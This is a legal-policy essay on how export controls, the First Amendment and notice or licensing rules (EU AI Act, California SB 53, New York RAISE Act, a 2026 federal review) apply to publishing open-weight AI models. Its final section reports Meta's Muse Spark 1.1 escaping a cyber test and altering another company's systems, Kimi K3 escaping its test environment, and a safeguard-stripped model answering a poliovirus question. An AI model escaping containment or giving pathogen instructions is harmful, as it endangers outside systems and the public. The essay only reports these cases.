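Joe Khawam, a lawyer who advised the State Department on export controls, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (September 2026) that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage at which people depend on something that a government can still withhold.

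Export controls can do little to restrict model weights after publication, for the same reason that restricting Philip Karn's diskette made little difference once anybody could buy the book. But models also need computing power, and chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that a few companies make. The November 2026 rule requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already supplied such companies had 90 days to obtain a license. BIS left out systems that recommend products or social media posts, because it did not think they posed the same threat.

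This rule handles remote access more conventionally than the letter to Anthropic did. BIS mainly controls the export of the chip and asks who will use it remotely, so it does not have to argue that every remote session is an export. The rule can make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to train its next model. It does much less to limit the use of a model that is already public, since people can run many open models on hardware they already own or rent elsewhere.

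According to an August 2026 Just Security article on American and Chinese technology, export controls may gain time and preserve leverage over the hardest parts of the supply chain, such as chipmaking machines, but they probably cannot determine who leads in AI when developers around the world adapt and share open models. These claims are compatible with Khawam's, because a control that delays a competitor's next model by a year can be worth having even if it has no effect on the previous one.

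### The dispute over Chinese open models

By the summer of 2026, the debate in Washington was largely about open models coming into the country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned Chinese developers that "open source is not open season on American IP", and later said sanctions were "on the table". A September article in Lawfare describes an effort to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

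Critics of the Chinese models complained, among other things, that their developers had copied American models, for example through distillation, and that China was giving models away to damage American companies. Trade law calls it dumping when a foreign producer sells below cost. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that predatory pricing usually makes sense only if the producer can raise its prices later, and that a laboratory can hardly do this with weights that everyone already has. This is a good answer if the laboratory wants to profit from the model itself, but a weaker one if it hopes to sell cloud services or if a government is paying for influence.

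Safety is a separate argument, and it also applies to American models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews would be ineffective unless the government could ban models that failed them, including open-weight ones. It acknowledges the common objection, quoting the reporter Tony Peng, that people share published weights "globally in minutes" and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American users. This objection is strongest against a ban on possession. A ban on commercial hosting would be easier to enforce, because a large cloud company cannot easily hide which models it offers, but it would do little to stop a criminal from running a copy at home.

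The EAR are poorly suited to any of this. They mainly govern what leaves the United States and what people abroad do with American items, and Chinese weights that anyone may download and share count as published like any others. Bessent's Treasury Department can forbid Americans to deal with a foreign company under the emergency economic powers that once supported the encryption rules, but those powers contain the exemption for informational materials that Legion invoked. If open weights fall under that exemption, the Treasury might be able to stop an American company from paying a Chinese laboratory for support but not from downloading the laboratory's model.

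## Whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights

No American court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech. Vagle (2026) considers the question unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, but other lawyers have argued confidently on each side. The encryption cases are the closest precedent, but they concerned source code that people wrote and read.

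Whether publishing weights is speech would determine how much the government has to prove in court. If it is not speech, a restriction needs only a rational purpose. If it is speech, a restriction aimed at what the weights can do would probably face intermediate scrutiny, the test the Sixth Circuit pointed to in *Junger*. A restriction aimed at ideas would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive that test. A system that requires permission to speak may also need the procedural safeguards that judges found missing in *Bernstein*.

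### Numbers that nobody reads

The case against protection builds on the judges' reasons for protecting source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, accepts that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but argues that people don't generally use weights this way. He prints the source code of a tiny model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't tell what the weights mean, and a typical model has billions of them. Rozenshtein concludes that weights serve mainly as instructions to a computer.

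Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech merely because people can learn a great deal by examining them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who criticized *Junger* for protecting code on the ground that it conveys information about programming. Kerr argued that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand somebody the lock and let them take it apart, but that this does not make the padlock speech. By the court's test everything would be speech, even a bank robbery, because everything conveys information about itself.

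The comparison with scientific data is a stronger argument. People can't read the raw output of a DNA sequencer either, yet the First Amendment may protect its publication because of its scientific value. Rozenshtein grants that weights are in a sense a compressed version of the training data, but he replies that people mainly use them to run models. That is true of most releases, but a university laboratory may publish a small model's weights so that other researchers can check its findings, which is much closer to publishing data. Judge Nelson's dissent in *Bernstein* had the same weakness as Rozenshtein's reply, because it relied on what most people did with encryption code.

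Law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) also point out, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, that no human writes weights, because a training process produces them. A Supreme Court test for expressive conduct asks whether somebody meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience would probably understand it, and in their view raw weights fail both parts. They made this argument while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. It would have required developers either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions that were probably impossible once anyone could download the weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

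They argue similarly that a particular answer from a model does not express what its developers think, because the developers built it to produce almost any text. ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, which its engineers probably know nothing about, and it can name a favorite Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI would rank him last.

The argument that developers do not author a model's weights is stronger than the argument that weights convey no particular message. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a parade, the Supreme Court said that protection does not depend on a clear message, since otherwise it would not cover Jackson Pollock's paintings. But Pollock made his paintings, whereas no developer picks the billions of numbers in a model. Better tools for interpreting weights would weaken the argument that people cannot read them. Salib and his co-authors supported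 that argument in 2024 by writing that experts had needed months to begin interpreting a medium-sized model.

*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also concludes that weights are predominantly functional and that distributing them is conduct. It distinguishes the weights from the model's answers, which people may have a right to receive.

### Weights as a record of human writing

Developers choose a model's training data and train it further to answer in particular ways, though they do not choose each weight. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that these choices justify strong First Amendment protection.

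Paradis begins by distinguishing an AI system's algorithms, which perform calculations, from its weights, which are the data the algorithms use. On this view only the algorithms are instructions, which reverses Rozenshtein's description. Paradis accepts that the government has considerable room to regulate instructions, since courts have let it punish people for distributing directions for evading taxes, making drugs or committing murder for hire. But Paradis argues that a language model's weights encode the patterns of an enormous body of human writing, which is plainly speech.

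Paradis then relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court majority wrote that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis argues that developers also curate when they select training data and decide how much each kind should count. If both the training data and its selection are speech, he sees no reason to protect the resulting model less.

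He has a good answer to the objection that weights are unreadable. A song is still speech when it is recorded on a compact disc or sent through a fiber-optic cable, even though nobody can read the marks or the pulses. A song can also be speech without having a message that listeners could put into words.

The comparison is also weaker because a disc player reproduces the song that the musicians recorded, while a language model produces text that nobody wrote in response to questions its developers never saw. Paradis acknowledges that a model transforms its source material far more than a recording does, but he doubts that this matters legally. It might matter because the compilation in *NetChoice* was a feed that users saw. People who download weights usually never see the training data, which many developers keep secret, so it is hard to say that the developer is presenting a compilation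 to them.

Paradis is more convincing when he imagines one model trained only on Fox News transcripts and another trained only on MSNBC's. Users would notice the difference, and a developer could release either model to promote a point of view. A law that banned only one would discriminate against that viewpoint. Even Salib and his co-authors agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government.

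This example supports strict scrutiny for laws aimed at a model's opinions, but Paradis also wants it for laws that target a model's size or development. A computation threshold applies equally to both news models, as does a test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon. It is hard to see why such rules should face strict scrutiny merely because the model file also reflects editorial choices.

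Paradis's theory also covers only language models. He assumes that the weights of a model trained on the game of Go or on protein folding receive whatever protection scientific data generally receives. A government worried about biology models could therefore accept his argument and still regulate some of the models that concern it most.

### The people who want to run the model

A separate argument for protection rests on the rights of the people who use the model and doesn't depend on who wrote the weights or whether anyone can read them.

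The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment limits restrictions on publishing model weights. CDT (2024) conceded that weights are more like a very complex database than like code, and that it might matter to courts that people cannot understand them directly. But it argued that people can "read" weights by running them with other software, which gives them a vast range of text and images for creative, educational or scientific work. CDT concluded that weights are "not only expressive but uniquely so". The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), also submitted to the department, argued that the First Amendment limits restrictions on both publishing and using open models.

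The legal basis is the right to receive information. Barthold's *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collects the Supreme Court's decisions on this right, although he applies them to models' answers rather than their weights. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller for possessing an obscene book. It reasoned that if booksellers were liable for every book on their shelves, they would stock only those they had checked, and the public would have less to read. Barthold argues that restrictions on AI companies burden the public in the same way. Restrictions on publishing weights could do so too.

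Rozenshtein accepts part of this. He writes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code is not itself speech. He also writes that limits on weights might violate users' rights if they prevented people from using models. But he replies that most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud, so they do not need the weights.

That reply became less persuasive in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to turn off two hosted models for everyone within a day. People who have a copy of the weights do not depend on a company that officials can pressure. They can also modify the model and use it without sending private documents to anyone. Still, courts applying intermediate scrutiny often consider whether people have other ways to communicate, so access to hosted models would help the government's case.

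The users' argument also assumes that the First Amendment covers a model's answers, and one of the first judges to consider this was doubtful. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, but the judge refused to dismiss it, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were speech. Barthold strongly criticizes the ruling. The case later settled, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

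The best argument for protection is the one based on users, because it does not require a court to treat a list of numbers as an essay. But it is weaker against a rule that targets a few dangerous abilities than against one that cuts people off from language models in general. If the First Amendment applies to the narrower rule at all, courts would most likely use intermediate scrutiny. Salib and his co-authors think courts would apply that standard at most, because models are tools for expression.

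### DVD software and gun files

Later cases about code show how intermediate scrutiny can work in practice. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit concluded that code doesn't have to be readable to count as speech. It reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and would be no harder for most people to understand than a work in Sanskrit.

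This only partly helps Paradis and CDT, because a novel in ones and zeros began as a text that someone wrote. The court still ruled against the publisher, upholding an order against posting the program because the law targeted its ability to unlock DVDs and restricted expression only incidentally. CDT summarizes *Junger* as a ruling that the government had failed to justify its controls, but the Sixth Circuit sent that question back to the trial judge. *Corley* is therefore the better guide to how a court might weigh the evidence, and the government's side won that case. The decision still binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

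The newest appellate ruling concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend federal export controls on the files during the company's legal challenge. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech, but a dissenting judge relied on *Corley* to argue that they were. The State Department settled with the company in 2018. New Jersey then threatened the company with legal action. The state also made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026).

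Defense Distributed also challenged the New Jersey law and lost in the Third Circuit on February 12, 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment covers some computer code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company's files included both plain-text documents about gun laws and designs ready to load into a printer, and its complaint did not explain what each of the more technical files did. The company declined the trial judge's invitation to add the missing facts, so the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal. Because those facts were missing, the trial judge had not ruled on the question of prior restraint.

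*In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), by the gun-control group Everytown Law, treats the Third Circuit's ruling as a broad victory for regulation, but Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that it improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. Everytown's title overstates the holding. The court decided only that the company had not given it enough information to tell whether the First Amendment protected these files.

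The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with additional signs of expressiveness. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but filed a response on November 25 after the Court requested one, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). By early December, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case, and it turns down most petitions.

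If the Third Circuit's test stands, a developer who wanted to publish weights would have to describe an expressive use in some detail. The developer of a language model could cite researchers who study the weights, writers who use the model, and the choices that gave the model a particular character. A court might accept all of these, or it might count only expressive use of the weights themselves and not what people later write with them.

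The facts of the first case about weights could therefore matter a great deal. After the government's letter to Anthropic, the policy writer Dean Ball called for lawyers to look for the best "fact patterns" and for people outside the laboratories who could sue. He wanted to get beyond the slogan that code is speech. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes his remarks. A university that wanted to share a small research model would make a more sympathetic plaintiff than a company releasing a model that had just broken into a test network.

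### Three kinds of rule

Congress or an agency would have to write a rule without knowing which of these arguments a court will accept. Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible because a deadline or a right to go to court would burden the government little, while omitting a safeguard can lead a court to strike down the whole system, as happened in Fletcher's 1999 ruling.

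A rule should also exempt the research papers and training code that accompany many releases. People write both for other people to read, so both are much closer than weights are to what the judges protected in *Bernstein* and *Junger*. If officials had to approve a paper on training methods before publication, the government would face the classic objection to censorship, even if the weights themselves were only a machine part.

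The government could require a company that plans to post the weights of a large language model to get a license first, to give notice and wait, or to send a notice on the day it posts them. The table is based on the assumption that publishing the weights is speech.

| Rule | Main legal issue | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| License | Prior restraint | That officials follow clear standards and decide quickly, and that a court can promptly review a refusal |
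| Notice and waiting period | Prior restraint if officials can object; otherwise mainly intermediate scrutiny of the delay | What officials do with the time, and why they need all of it |
| Notice at release | Compelled disclosure | That the information serves an important purpose and the rule does not demand much more than that purpose requires |

### A license before release

Under a license requirement, a company cannot post model weights until an official agrees. CDT put this at the top of its list of constitutionally doubtful options. It expected a court to treat the requirement as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional, even if the government delegated the decision to a private body.

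The government would find it especially hard to defend a refusal to allow publication. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court would not let it stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although officials warned of serious harm. Evidence that a model might someday help an unknown person build a weapon would probably not show the direct and immediate danger that some justices demanded. Test results showing that the model reliably gave novices a working design would be stronger evidence, but harm would still depend on what someone else did with the model.

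The government's best response is that it would be licensing a capability rather than censoring ideas. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a city's permit requirement for large park events. It held that a permit system that does not depend on what people intend to say does not need the full *Freedman* safeguards if officials follow adequate standards and courts can review their decisions. A license based on published tests for dangerous abilities might qualify, and the government would then have to satisfy intermediate scrutiny.

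Salib and his co-authors think rules of this kind would survive a First Amendment challenge. They compare them to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it prevents protesters from burning effigies. The comparison works if officials apply the same test to everybody. Salib and his co-authors say a regulator would go too far by rejecting safety certifications without reading them, or by deliberately setting standards that no developer could meet. Their argument concerned a bill under which developers would certify their own models, so it does not fully answer the objection to a license that officials can refuse at their discretion.

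The difference matters for the federal review of new models that began in 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the review as a de facto licensing system. It says the administration has not published the framework, so it is unclear even which models are covered. The government can answer that participation is voluntary. If a court decided that participation was compulsory in practice and that releasing a model was speech, unpublished standards would be very hard to defend, because neither the developer nor a judge could check whether officials had followed them.

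No court has decided whether prior restraint doctrine applies to weights. If weights are not speech, the First Amendment would not stop Congress from requiring a license to publish them, although it might still prevent officials from using the license to punish a developer for its political views.

### Notice with a waiting period

Under the second rule, the company would notify officials 30 days before posting the weights. How a court would view this depends on what officials can do during those 30 days.

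If the government can forbid the release, the rule is a license under which silence counts as approval. Its firm deadline is an advantage over the rules that Fletcher rejected. The rule could meet the other *Freedman* requirements by making the government ask a judge for an order before the 30 days ended. The company could then publish unless the government persuaded the judge that this particular model was too dangerous.

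If officials can use the waiting period only to prepare, the rule is easier to justify. They might warn hospitals about a new hacking ability or fix a flaw in government software. But the company still cannot publish when it wants to, and CDT notes that a prior restraint "freezes" speech even if only for a time. The government would need to explain why a week would be too short and why notice on the day of release would be too late. That would be difficult if officials had no plan for using the time.

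Courts have been skeptical of long notice periods for marches and demonstrations. The Ninth Circuit struck down a 20-day requirement in 1984, and the Sixth Circuit struck down a 30-day one in 2005. This was partly because people often march in response to the news, and a protest loses much of its force after a month. A company usually plans a major model release well in advance, so a delay would burden it less. The burden would be greater for a researcher who wanted to publish a corrected model quickly or answer a public claim with evidence.

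The encryption cases offer little guidance here, because the main rulings concerned the licensing system that came before the 30-day review of commercial products.

### Notice at the time of release

Requiring notice only at the moment of release removes most of the prior restraint problem, because the company can email the government and post the weights without waiting for a reply. An official who dislikes the model or its developer cannot stop publication by refusing permission or ignoring the email.

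Small formalities can still violate the First Amendment. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), one of Barthold's examples, the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Returning a card is easy, but the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the government may not make people ask for what they want to read. In *Watchtower Bible v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Court struck down an Ohio village's rule that people had to register for a permit before going door to door to promote a cause. The permit was free and the village issued it routinely, but the rule prevented anonymous and spontaneous conversations between neighbors.

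Unlike the postal law, a notice requirement for large AI models would not single out political material. It would also apply to a small number of developers, while the rule in *Watchtower* applied to everyone who wanted to talk to a neighbor. A version that covered every hobbyist who posted a modified model would be closer to *Watchtower*, particularly if it required real names.

The main legal issue is compelled disclosure. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and a notice rule requires developers to tell the government something. CDT warned that any required disclosures from open-model developers would face First Amendment scrutiny and would have to be "narrowly tailored and well-designed".

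Courts apply different tests to compelled disclosure. The most lenient, from *Zauderer* (1985), lets states require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information about their services in advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A report to the government about a free model is not an advertisement, so this test may not apply. Courts apply strict scrutiny to many other laws that compel people to say particular things.

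"Exacting scrutiny" falls between these. The Supreme Court applied it in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), a challenge to California's requirement that charities send its attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had to show that the requirement was closely related to an important interest and narrowly tailored to it, but could not. The Court accepted that preventing fraud was important, but found no case in which collecting the names in advance had helped an investigation. The attorney general's office could instead have asked a charity for the names when it had a reason to.

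The encryption notice would have been open to the same objection, since BIS did not review the emails. The government could have answered that the NSA used them, but it would have needed evidence. *Bonta* differs in that the donors feared harassment and the case concerned their freedom of association. A developer who posts a model under its own name has already revealed most of what a short notice would contain. Still, a government that collected notices about AI models and did nothing with them would have a weak case under this test.

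The constitutionality of a notice requirement also depends on what developers must report. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. Requiring developers to report a model's internet address and the amount of computation used to train it would be much safer legally than requiring their opinion of the model's dangers to society, which would invite the same objection as the California law.

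These compelled disclosure arguments could still be made if weights are not speech, because the notice itself consists of words. But the notice would then resemble a tax return or a product registration, and courts seldom treat ordinary business reports as a First Amendment problem.

The penalty for forgetting the notice could also affect whether the notice rule survives a First Amendment challenge. A programmer who forgot the encryption email had exported controlled software without a license, so Bernstein's lawyers could argue that Bernstein still had to satisfy the government before he could speak. Congress could avoid this argument by making the notice a separate duty with a modest fine, so that a late email would not make the publication itself illegal.

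No court has tested this distinction on published software.

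## Notice and review duties that already exist for AI models

Europe, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of very large AI models to report on them. The US government has tried three arrangements since 2023, and China has drafted export controls that would cover some open releases. These measures differ in what triggers them and in what the developer provides, to whom and when. Not all apply to open-weight models.

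Most of these duties apply above a threshold of computation used in training. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York chose 10^26, the same figure as in BIS's abandoned entry for model weights. Meyer and Tsang (2024) pointed out in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* that, as of April 2024, the European threshold covered some existing models, but no publicly known model had exceeded 5 × 10^25 operations, so the American threshold concerned only future models.

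### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that present "systemic risk". According to the *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is as capable as the most advanced models and so belongs in this class. The Act's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

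Developers usually learn this well before training ends, because they have to plan the computation and reserve the chips. Suppose a company decides in January on a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations and intends to publish the weights in September. It has to notify the Commission by early February, about seven months before the release. Under the US encryption rule, developers could send the email at the same time as they published the code.

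The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. Article 52 does not require the developer to give the address of the weights, or even to mention a plan to publish them. The developer may add arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects those arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

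Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for a reply before releasing the model. But the notice brings the developer under continuing supervision, whereas nothing more was normally required after the encryption email. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Protection against theft matters before release but makes little sense once anyone may download the weights.

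The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, including one below the threshold or one that its developer failed to report. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Three weeks after these powers began, the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

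### Why an open license does not remove the European duty

The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers of open-source models from the AI Act's requirement to prepare technical documentation for officials and for companies that build on the model. The exemption applies only if the license lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's FAQ adds that the developer may not charge for the model, a condition similar to the one about royalties in the encryption rule of January 2000.

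Article 53 lists the duties this exemption removes, and notifying the Commission is not among them. The exemption also does not apply to models with systemic risk, so their developers must prepare the documentation as well.

*Recital 104*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, states that transparency and an open license are not sufficient reason to exempt these models. That is sensible, because the exemption covers paperwork that an open release partly replaces. A company that can inspect a model needs less documentation from its developer, but making the model downloadable does not make it less dangerous.

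Recital 112 calls early notice "especially important" for models that developers plan to release as open source, because measures to comply with the Act may be harder to carry out after release. On this view, early notice matters more for these models because nobody can recall published weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya and the data protection consultancy DATUREX both reproduce the recital.

The duty also applies to American developers. The Act covers companies based outside the EU, and the Commission counts a download as one way of placing a model on the European market. A California laboratory that posts a large enough model for worldwide download therefore has to notify the Commission.

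People who adapt an open model rarely have to send anything. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if their changes use more than a third as much computation as the original training, a cutoff the encryption rule did not have. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^25, far beyond a hobbyist's budget. If the person making the changes cannot find out how much computation the original training of a systemic-risk model took, the guidelines use a third of 10^25 instead, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as the cutoff for systemic-risk models. Anyone who exceeds the cutoff must notify the Commission too.

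### California's report at release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The developer must publish a "transparency report" on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one.

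The basic report gives the release date, the developer's website and contact information, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on those uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can put all of this in the model card, the description that usually accompanies a release.

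Publishing weights almost certainly counts as deploying a model under SB 53, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Customers of a hosted model can use it but cannot copy it, so the definition fits a download even better. The law exempts sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it. That exception would cover a confidential copy for a testing company, but hardly a file that anyone may download for any purpose, even if many of the people who want it are researchers.

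SB 53 does not require anyone to send the transparency report to the state. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries from large developers about the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. It also receives reports of serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days of their discovery. Releasing a model does not trigger either kind of report, so officials learn of a new open model only if they look at the developer's website or hear about it in the news.

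The incident reports are also less informative for open models. A company that hosts its own model can check its records for misuse, but it may never hear about an accident involving a copy on someone else's computer. The 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident, so SB 53 does not penalize a developer for failing to report one it could not have known about.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A developer that publishes its report late can be fined, but the delay does not make the release itself an offense, whereas forgetting the encryption email did.

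### New York's report and registration

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an extensive amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's threshold, its definition of "deploy" and its transparency report. Publishing weights counts as deployment in New York too, and the report is due by the time of release.

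The law does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A website that stores thousands of open models for download therefore does not have to file reports on them. Accredited universities in New York are also exempt when they conduct academic AI research, although few could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

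Open weights came up in the negotiations over incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the terms on which Hochul signed the original bill, which let a developer describe the limits of its own knowledge of an incident if an unaffiliated person had modified the model. The Senate's text of the amendment does not repeat this wording, but a developer still cannot report facts it does not have.

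New York, unlike California, also requires large developers to register. A company with more than $500 million in revenue may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the office's costs. The office opened registration in the fall of 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives January 1 as the deadline.

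The statement mainly describes the developer, giving its business names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The developer renews it every two years or when the facts change. Unless the office asks for more, a developer could publish the weights of several models between renewals without filing anything new. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

New York's law is closer in form to the encryption rule than California's is, because it bars a company that has not filed from releasing its model. But the law gives the office no explicit power to reject a complete statement, so it works as a registration rather than a license. The office can also adopt rules requiring further reports, so New York could probably require companies to notify officials when they release a model without passing another law.

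### The federal reports that ended in 2025

For a little over a year, the US government also required companies to report on large AI models. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report their plans for training models with more than 10^26 operations, who possessed the weights, how they were protecting them and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23.

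In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make these reports routine. A company would email BIS every quarter if it was training a model above 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have to report too. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.

BIS planned to collect AI reports by email, as it does encryption notices, but it meant to track training rather than publication. A company developing an open-weight model would have reported on the same schedule as one developing a closed model, and would not have had to send a separate notice on the day it posted the weights. Officials might have known about the model for months without knowing when it would become public.

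The order dealt with published weights separately, asking the Commerce Department for a report on powerful models with "widely available" weights. A Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, collected more than 330 public comments. According to Meyer and Tsang, the agency recommended in July 2024 that the government gather evidence before restricting any open models, while leaving restrictions possible later. Meyer and Tsang thought the reporting duty fitted this advice because the reports would supply some of the evidence.

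The government had little time to gather this information before President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. BIS had not finalized its rule by then and does not appear to have done so since.

### The voluntary review of 2026

As Conner describes it, the executive order of June 2, 2026, again sought early information, this time through a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order also stated that it created no licensing requirement. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could take part and still give officials much less time.

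Companies provide access to the model itself rather than a report about it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August that the review examines what models can do in cyberattacks and covers only "state-of-the-art" closed models that pose a national security risk. Officials learn far more from testing a model than they would from an internet address, but testing takes time and skilled people, which limits how many models they can examine.

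The administration was still withholding the framework's details in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, so the public does not know how officials define "state-of-the-art".

### The exclusion of open-weight models

Reports differ slightly on which open-weight models the US review excludes. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes an exemption for those made by US companies, while MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reads it as covering Chinese ones as well. The difference may matter little, since a Chinese laboratory has few reasons to volunteer an unreleased model to the US government.

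The White House has not explained the decision. Tech Brew suggests that officials may have seen little use in reviewing a model whose safeguards anyone can remove after downloading it, but says they more likely wanted to encourage American companies to publish more models and compete with cheap Chinese ones. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had said the administration was "extremely interested" in promoting American open-source models. MacCarthy also attributes the decision partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He argues that they were right to oppose a ban but got an exemption that went too far.

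MacCarthy's main argument is that publishing a model does not make it safer. He gives the example of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because the testing company had misconfigured the test environment. The model then altered another company's internal systems. In August 2026, Meta was planning to release the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the newer model from the testing that the older one would need. He adds that Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, also escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

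His answer to the objection about removable safeguards is weaker. He says people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning the models or by training another model on their answers. That is true, but the owner of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer, whereas nobody can supervise a copy on a private computer.

Officials could better answer the objection by testing open models with their safeguards already removed, rather than skipping the test. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. This does not prove that the instructions would have worked, but a specialist reviewer could find out. The result would remain useful after publication because it would describe what a malicious user could obtain.

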